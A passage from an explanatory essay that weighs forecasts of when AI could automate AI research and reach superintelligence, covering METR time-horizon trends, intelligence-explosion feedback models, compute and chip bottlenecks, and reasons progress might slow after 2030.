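| One month, 50% success | June 2027 | June 2027 | January 2028 | December 2027 |
| One year, 50% success | July 2028 | March 2028 | March 2030 | July 2029 |
| One year, 80% success | April 2029 | August 2028 | August 2031 | March 2030 |
| Ten years, 50% success | July 2029 | September 2028 | February 2032 | June 2030 |

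These dates are for a one-year horizon on software tasks, not for superintelligence. An AI that reaches that horizon might be an Automated Coder, or it might lack some ability that METR doesn't test. Even for this narrow milestone, reasonable assumptions give dates from early 2028 to the summer of 2031. Errors in the estimate of today's horizon matter less. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter, the dates that assume a steady trend slip by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

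Recent results fit the faster pace better. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would take the best model to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and chose a median forecast of 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. By November the best model had reached about 40 hours.

Extrapolating from a single jump would be a mistake, though. After Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explored a doubling time of one month, without endorsing it. At that rate, task length would grow from 87 hours to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026, but nothing close to that has happened.

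The slower pace could also return. *METR Time Horizons* attributes some of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the budget, but they can't once it is a large part.

### Should the curve bend upwards?

*AI 2027* gives two reasons to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. AI might speed up the research that improves it, and later doublings might be easier. A person who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year project, while going from one hour to two may require learning to plan. There is also a logical argument for faster growth. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

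The blogger titotal criticised this part of their model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months in total. The horizon would therefore become infinite in November 2029, even if today's horizon were one minute. The choice of curve therefore determines much of the forecast, regardless of how capable AI is today. titotal argued that the team had justified that choice poorly and that the curve fit METR's past data badly. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but maintained that the forecasts also rested on judgement outside the model. The group has since replaced the model.

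The measurements so far fall between the two sides. The curve in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, as a reader noted in the thread under *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. In May 2026, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was still below that, at 3 hours 6 minutes. But steady seven-month doublings from GPT-5 would have given only about one hour by then, or an hour and a half using METR's upward revision of GPT-5's figure.

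More sophisticated curve-fitting doesn't settle whether AI capability is growing faster than exponentially. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. A year later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, and found that several of the faster-growing ones did well. A forecast that depends on faster-than-exponential growth needs separate support, such as evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

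It is just as hard to tell from the data whether progress will level off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early data points can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a fair description of the past, but an S-curve would show no such sign until late.

### Does the benchmark resemble real work?

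METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. METR argues that its estimate of the growth rate generalizes better than its estimate of the level of ability, because it found similar exponential growth from different starting points in other fields.

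The November measurements included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, and it is much more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

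Companies may also train their models for the skills that benchmarks measure. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress are concentrated in those fields. A fourth measure, based on coding with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little early data.

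Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so later training on benchmark-style tasks can't improve it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This makes it hard to attribute recent progress solely to training on benchmark-style tasks. However, the loss was measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, so it is further evidence about code but little evidence about judgement.

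The most direct challenge uses records of actual work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with those METR's tasks would imply for the same models, estimated from their ECI scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the implied horizon is 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

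Naam considers three replies: that the ECI is the wrong basis for the estimate, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and a few more failures would sharply shorten its horizon even if it handled long tasks well.

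Taken at face value, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the real-work horizon were growing as fast as METR's, the gap would delay any milestone by a year and a half at the 3.6-month pace, or by three years at the 7-month pace, enough to move several dates in the table into the 2030s. More damagingly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling times would be the wrong ones for forecasting when AI can take over research.

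## How fast could automated research lead to superintelligence?

Past trends may stop being a good guide once AI can do AI research, because progress would depend less and less on the pace of human researchers. Forecasters therefore model the feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. Their estimates of the time from automated research to superintelligence range from months to many years, largely because nobody has good measurements of a few crucial numbers.

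### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released the most detailed of these models, the AI Futures Model, at the end of 2025. It simulates progress at the leading AI company. The main inputs are the company's computing power, its human staff, the share of coding that AI can do, and AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing what to study, selecting experiments and learning from the results. These inputs determine how fast the company's software improves. Better software adds to the company's effective compute, which sets the abilities of the next AI, and the cycle repeats.

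The first stage lasts until the Automated Coder arrives. The original version extended METR's time-horizon trend to a guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The trend could slow if growth in chips, investment or staff slowed, and it could speed up for the same reasons as in *AI 2027*.

The second stage runs from there to the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI writes all the code, but the best people still have better judgement about which experiments to run. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves, and how soon the company runs short of computing power for the experiments it can code.

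The third stage is the takeoff to superintelligence. Because compute for experiments is scarce by then, extra coding ability is worth less and less, and the fastest takeoffs usually come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. New ideas also get harder to find. With median inputs, better taste alone can't make up for this, and each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. The other simulations can still reach superintelligence as compute grows, but more slowly.

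Research taste is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate. The group estimated how fast AI's research taste would improve from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, which may not be a good guide to scientific judgement.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift and company revenue to the time horizons the group was using to date the first stage, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes engineers twice as fast was a compromise between very different figures. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2. The METR figure was probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

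Those employees' answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought the growth was slower.

The group's revenue yardstick relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' ECI scores. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in ECI, and each forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers, so the forecasters give uplift the most weight.

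All three yardsticks gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This is weak confirmation, since he guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. (It has since run the model conditioned on METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.)

### The feedback equation

Much of the other work on takeoff relies on a single equation from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

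dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is A^(−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. More effort therefore raises the growth rate, while past progress lowers it.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, while progress continues but slows if λ is smaller. Economists often write the condition for acceleration as r = λ/β > 1.

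When λ exceeds β, solving the equation shows that A^−(λ−β) falls in a straight line over time. A becomes infinite when that line reaches zero, after

1 ÷ ((λ−β) × g),

where g is the growth rate at the start. A g of 1.8 a year is about sixfold annual growth, because e^1.8 is about 6, and it matches the estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues. If λ−β is 0.2, the time to runaway growth is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1.8) = 2.8 years. If λ−β is 0.5, it is 1.1 years.

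The time to a large but finite improvement is more useful. The table uses a thousandfold improvement in software, which would take nearly four years at the starting rate.

| λ−β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time to runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 8.3 years | Never |
| 0 | The same | 3.8 years | Never |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
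| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Over this distance, the forecast date depends much more on the size of λ − β than on whether it is positive, although most debate is about whether λ exceeds β. Values of λ − β slightly below and slightly above zero give nearly the same date.

The starting rate, g, matters too, because doubling it halves every time in the table, and full automation could raise it suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 of them to do a researcher's daily work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of human ones. Such a workforce might speed up research a thousand times or only a few times, depending mainly on whether it could test its ideas.

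### Why nothing reaches infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts this example and then applies the same mathematics to AI. With λ−β at 0.39 and software efficiency initially doubling every 4.5 months, the paper calculates runaway growth after 16.65 months, but presents this as an illustration and not a forecast.

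One obstacle is the time each round of the feedback loop takes. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if this time can't fall below some minimum, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite, however large the individual gains. Li and colleagues reach the same result by adding a fixed delay to the equation.

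The delay would matter long before infinity, because the tenth doubling in the bottom row of the table takes about five days, while Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, and one run can include many improvements, but it seems unlikely that a whole company could work at that speed. The AI Futures Project's August revision added the time needed to train new models, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecast.

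Software improvement also has a limit, though nobody knows where it is. If λ−β is 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast once software has improved a hundredfold. If it is 0.2, that takes a 100,000-fold improvement, and AI might run out of better algorithms or useful data first. Ord thinks a likely course is for growth to speed up until the loop is as short as it can be, continue at a very fast but steady rate, and then level off. That could still produce superintelligence in a year or two.

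### When experiments need computing power

The equation so far includes only thinking as an input to research, but research also requires experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces effort with a combination of labour and experiment compute. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other. Careful thought can largely make up for fewer experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. In the table, s is the share of the research budget spent on compute.

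| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for accelerating growth with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−s) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

The last condition is very demanding, because if ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone could produce an intelligence explosion. In the middle case, the outcome depends on compute's share of the research budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two thirds, so λ has to be more than three times β, not just larger than it.

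How much research depends on compute can shift the forecast by decades. Chan and colleagues use average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values and a g of 1.8, a thousandfold improvement takes 1.3 years if compute doesn't matter. With a fixed stock of chips, it takes more than 40 years if the elasticity is exactly 1 and two thirds of the budget goes on compute.

Companies will keep buying chips, however. Epoch AI found that sales of AI computing power were growing 2.5-fold a year. If experiment compute grows at that rate, the thousandfold improvement takes a little over four years, which is close to the time it would take at today's pace. So even with a moderate compute bottleneck, AI progress could continue at roughly its present speed after automation, getting faster or slower depending on how quickly computing power grows.

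### What researchers have managed to measure

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields, computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort, since language models use many ideas from other fields and companies no longer publish much of their best work.

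A second method uses OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. Research inputs grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year and efficiency at 1.1, so r is slightly less than 1. Cutting either set of estimates to a third to allow for compute, as in the middle row of the table, puts all of them below 1.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some gains credited to better software may be due to growing compute, as with the sixfold figure for algorithmic progress, and Chan and colleagues note that this would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after initial training, which would make them too low.

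The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, λ−β would fall from 0.39 to 0.28 and the time to runaway growth would rise from 1.4 years to 2.0. Estimates of r alone therefore can't determine the speed of a takeoff.

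Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions the equation. The standard version implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which allows more copies of an AI to run, from capability, which lets AI do research tasks that it couldn't do before. An explosion needs both, because the tasks left to humans would slow the research if AI gained no new capabilities, and the same computing power would have to cover more and more tasks if efficiency didn't improve.

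The central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 1 again as the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, which is probably too high as a forecast because the model leaves out experiment compute. Tadepalli's more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fastest fifth.

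*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI's current help with research is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The paper estimates that making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and assumes that efficiency has grown as fast as research inputs, with both tripling each year. Each ECI point then has to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Reports from engineers suggest the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

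That seems well below the threshold, but only if efficiency triples each year. If it grows sixfold, as in the worked example above, the threshold falls to 9.4%, and the loop is already almost strong enough. If it grows tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold is about 7%, and the loop has passed it. On the other hand, research inputs may have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are also weak evidence, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

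### Is compute really a bottleneck?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek that covers 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought far more computing power per employee. If the growth of frontier models is ignored, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes. But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, each experiment became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, so they treat this as roughly zero.

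The second estimate rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which in effect fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training and research, but they are far enough apart to cast doubt on the result.

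The remaining disagreement is about how small an experiment can be and still be reliable. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu point out that this is a one-time gain unless AI keeps finding ways to make the tests smaller. More efficient algorithms don't remove the compute constraint either, because they reduce the compute needed for the frontier model and the experiment in the same proportion, and companies then train a larger frontier model.

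People who expect a fast takeoff reply that millions of AI researchers could choose their experiments far more carefully than a few thousand people do, and could concentrate on questions that need little compute. Past data can't test this well, because no company has had so much research labour relative to its compute. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for the bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists agents' weakness at open-ended research as another unresolved bottleneck, though possibly not a critical one.

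### From automated research to superintelligence

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has done much of the work supporting the view that automated research could lead to superintelligence quickly. His earlier Full Takeoff Model divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on compute and algorithms move that prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

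In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth later looked at what happens after full automation. They concluded that software has probably improved fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and that the first fully automated AI developers might produce dramatically more advanced systems "within months" on fixed computing power. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, are more cautious about whether an explosion will happen. If their central values hold and no other bottleneck appears, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

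Neither result translates directly into a date for superintelligence. Most of these models measure how efficiently software runs, and Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably change little. Nobody knows whether getting from an automated researcher to a superintelligence would take a tenfold improvement in software or a millionfold one. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the acceleration might be narrow. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving much more slowly in fields such as biology that need slow real-world experiments. In that case, superintelligence would arrive well after AI research had accelerated, because it requires ability in both kinds of field.

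Researchers who consider compute a serious bottleneck rarely estimate the gap in years, and Whitfill and Wu don't. The calculation above suggests about four years for a thousandfold improvement if chip supply keeps growing at its recent pace, and longer if it slows. It could take less time if AI also improves chip design and manufacturing, or earns enough money to pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that feedback loops of this kind can together produce explosive growth. But factories take years to build, so these loops are more likely to shorten a ten-year takeoff than a one-year one.

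Lifland's estimates are the most useful for dating superintelligence because they cover the whole period from Automated Coder to superintelligence. In December 2025 the model, run with his inputs, gave a 26% chance that this period would last less than a year and a 43% chance that it would last less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits automated chip research and production, and because AI companies could move to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo also adjusted the model's results towards faster takeoffs, and he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

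If an Automated Coder arrives in January 2028, Lifland's adjusted figures imply a 30% chance of superintelligence by January 2029 and a 60% chance by January 2031. The chance of superintelligence before 2030 would be somewhere between those two, leaving 40% to 70% for the 2030s and later, even with coding automated two years before the decade begins.

An early Automated Coder probably makes a fast takeoff more likely, so those figures may understate the speed of takeoff in this case. Doublings shorten at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model in 35% of simulations where full coding automation arrives in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations, because the same inputs speed up both coding automation and the takeoff that follows. Kokotajlo doubts that late coding automation would make a fast takeoff less likely, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then. A takeoff that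 begins in the mid-2030s could therefore be faster than one that begins in 2028.

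## What could delay superintelligence into the 2030s or beyond?

Most early forecasts assume that AI companies can keep adding computing power and researchers at roughly today's rate until AI takes over the research. Later dates become more likely if those resources grow more slowly, or if AI stays weak at work that a computer can't check. Current methods might also lack something essential, and governments or companies might decide to slow AI development.

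### Money, factories and electricity

Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs has also slowed. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 47 times the figure for GPT-4, released three and a half years earlier. Training compute therefore grew by a factor of about 3 a year between those two models, compared with 4.6 a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

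Even the present pace of spending growth is hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of that growth would bring this one company's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, over 2% of the world economy. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the same quarter, so further growth will depend more on borrowing and outside investors.

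Chip factories may limit AI progress more than money does. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, explains that the supply of AI chips could grow much faster than total chip production because AI was taking over capacity once used for mobile phones. AI chips now take up around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories. These need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. If ASML's output allowed chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029, and chips became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

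Electricity is also a problem. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would use 40% or more. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips, although companies could keep using the ones they had.

More spending could ease some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, far less than the trillions that AI might earn. AI revenue can only get that high if AI keeps taking on new kinds of work, so this argument partly depends on continued progress. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that the obstacles to scaling until 2030 could probably be overcome.

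The leading companies can also outgrow the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output, as Epoch AI found OpenAI doing in 2025. But they can't do this for long. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled its own every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, it would own the entire supply within five years. Companies also need chips to serve customers, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply.

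The best reply is that AI progress sped up in 2026 even though training compute was growing more slowly than before. Better algorithms made up the difference, as Kaplan says they did at Anthropic. Companies are also getting more out of their hardware. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

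However, improving algorithms takes researchers, and their supply is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing quickly until the end of the decade and then more slowly in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then. Slower growth in compute would also limit how many experiments researchers could run.

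### Why the yearly chance should fall after 2030

If growth is fastest in the years up to 2030, AI is most likely to cross any given threshold in those years. Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks it will take anything up to ten more tenfold increases, with every amount in that range equally likely. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. That is roughly one tenfold increase a year, so the forecaster would give superintelligence about a 10% chance of arriving in each year of such growth.

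80,000 Hours also estimates that if growth in compute and in the research workforce both slowed sharply, two years of progress might take five to seven years. A tenfold increase would then take about three years, and each year's chance would be only 3.3%. The table assumes this slowdown happens at the start of 2030.

| Year | Chance of arrival that year, as seen from today | Chance of arrival that year, if it hasn't happened before |
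|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 2035 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 2039 | 3.3% | 8.3% |

The yearly chance falls by more than half in 2030, then slowly rises as less of the forecaster's range remains. Ruling out the earlier dates still raises the probability for the decade from 33% to 48%, but each year in it has a much lower probability than 2029 did. Without the slowdown, all of the remaining 70% would fall between 2030 and 2036.

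In practice, growth would slow gradually, spreading the drop over several years. The drop also depends on whether AI has taken over AI research by then. If an Automated Coder arrived in 2029, a takeoff might already be under way, and superintelligence could be more likely in 2031 than in any earlier year. The yearly chance should fall only if people are still doing most of the research after 2030.

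80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion about AI that can contribute to AI research. If nobody has built such AI by some point between 2028 and 2032, it expects the chance of someone building it in any given year to fall substantially. Assuming no major pause, it gives about a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It warns that these estimates can easily change by 25 percentage points from day to day.

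### Work that a computer can't mark

Reinforcement learning works less well when a computer can't check the answer, and it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a research direction was any good. 80,000 Hours builds its strongest case against AGI by 2030 on this problem. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and coding but stay poor at long, ill-defined work, which makes up a large part of most professional jobs. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes

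1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the engineer's speed.

The same weakness could reduce investment. Once AI had automated the work that computers can check, revenue would level off, free models would catch up with paid ones, and companies would have less to spend on chips.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced.

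A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. Suppose AI can do checkable tasks of 40 hours and open-ended tasks of one hour, and both lengths double at the same rate. After two doublings, it can do checkable tasks of 160 hours and open-ended tasks of four hours. The gap has grown from 39 hours to 156, but open-ended work is still the same number of doublings behind.

The delay depends heavily on how fast AI improves at open-ended work. Going from tasks that take people one hour to tasks that take them a working year of 2,000 hours requires 11 doublings in task length. Starting now, AI would get there in early 2030 if each doubling took 3.6 months, in spring 2033 if it took 7 months, and in late 2037 if it took a year.

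Nobody has measured that rate well. METR found similar growth on the messier tasks in its collection, which favours the earlier dates. Anecdotal evidence also suggests fast improvement. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, complained in January 2026 that AI's work was garbage after the first few sentences. In May he said that agents were doing in hours or days work that usually took people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months.

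80,000 Hours adds that companies can use AI to grade open-ended work, because judging a strategy is easier than devising one. This should help, but only as far as the AI's judgement can be trusted, and judgement is what the AI is supposed to be learning.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The newer essay gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless society found faster ways to test drugs.

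This argument is mostly about AI's effects, and is little evidence of when superintelligence will exist. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. An AI could be far better than people at every cognitive task before most hospitals had bought it.

Slow adoption could delay superintelligence indirectly. AI companies pay for chips partly out of revenue, so they would have less to spend if customers held back. AI might also need years of workplace data to learn some jobs, which it can only get once people use it at work. So far, revenue hasn't been a constraint. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies' revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

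In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. He points out that chess and Go programs went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Board games favour fast progress, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result. But his main point doesn't depend on board games, because the organisations that matter most for when superintelligence arrives are the AI companies, which can adopt their own models long before a hospital or a court does.

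### A missing ingredient

People keep learning as they work, while today's models do most of their learning before anyone uses them. An employee who has spent six months on a project knows its history and quirks, but an AI agent starts each task more like a new colleague who has been handed some notes. METR's time horizons don't capture much of this difference, because the people METR times are new to the project too.

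Some researchers and commentators have argued that AI won't be able to do most jobs until somebody solves this problem. 80,000 Hours cites Dwarkesh Patel, who made the argument in December 2025. The strong form of the argument is that AI needs both continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) and the ability to learn from far fewer examples, and that getting them will take a major breakthrough. But Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If he still thinks AI lacks these abilities, he must expect it to gain them soon. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a longstanding critic of language models, also said in 2025 that AGI was "several years" away.

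In late 2026 the argument is easier to find in a weaker form, as one risk among many. 80,000 Hours lists continual learning among the bottlenecks that could push AGI into the late 2030s, but thinks more pretraining and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, might be enough to get around the problem. With a long enough context window, an AI could read everything written about a project, so it might not need to remember working on it.

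*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that companies can't make up for slow learning by adding more data and computing power. It cites Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the increase companies have already made in reinforcement learning would take a million new data centres and five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year.

Better algorithms would greatly reduce the electricity needed. If they became six times as efficient every year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, four years of progress would cut the requirement about 1,300-fold, from five times the world's electricity supply to about 0.4% of it. Reinforcement learning may not improve that quickly, but Ord's figure would rule out AGI in the 2030s only if progress were very slow.

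The length of the delay depends on what kind of discovery is missing. According to 80,000 Hours, a new driver of progress has appeared every one or two years, such as training models to reason. More fundamental advances, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), have come about once a decade. If AI needs one of these and they arrive at random, the chance of getting one within t years is

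1 − e^(−t/10).

That gives a 26% chance by the end of 2029 and 73% by the end of 2039, passing 50% in late 2033. If AI needs only an ordinary advance, the kind that arrives every year and a half on average, the chance by the end of 2029 is 86%. These figures could be too high, because the next advance might not be the one AI needs. They could also be too low, because far more people are looking for advances than when the transformer was invented, and AI is increasingly helping them.

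A forecaster who takes this view seriously has less reason to lower the yearly chance of superintelligence after 2030, because discoveries that arrive at random are as likely in 2033 as in 2028, at least until the number of researchers stops growing.

### Deliberate slowdown

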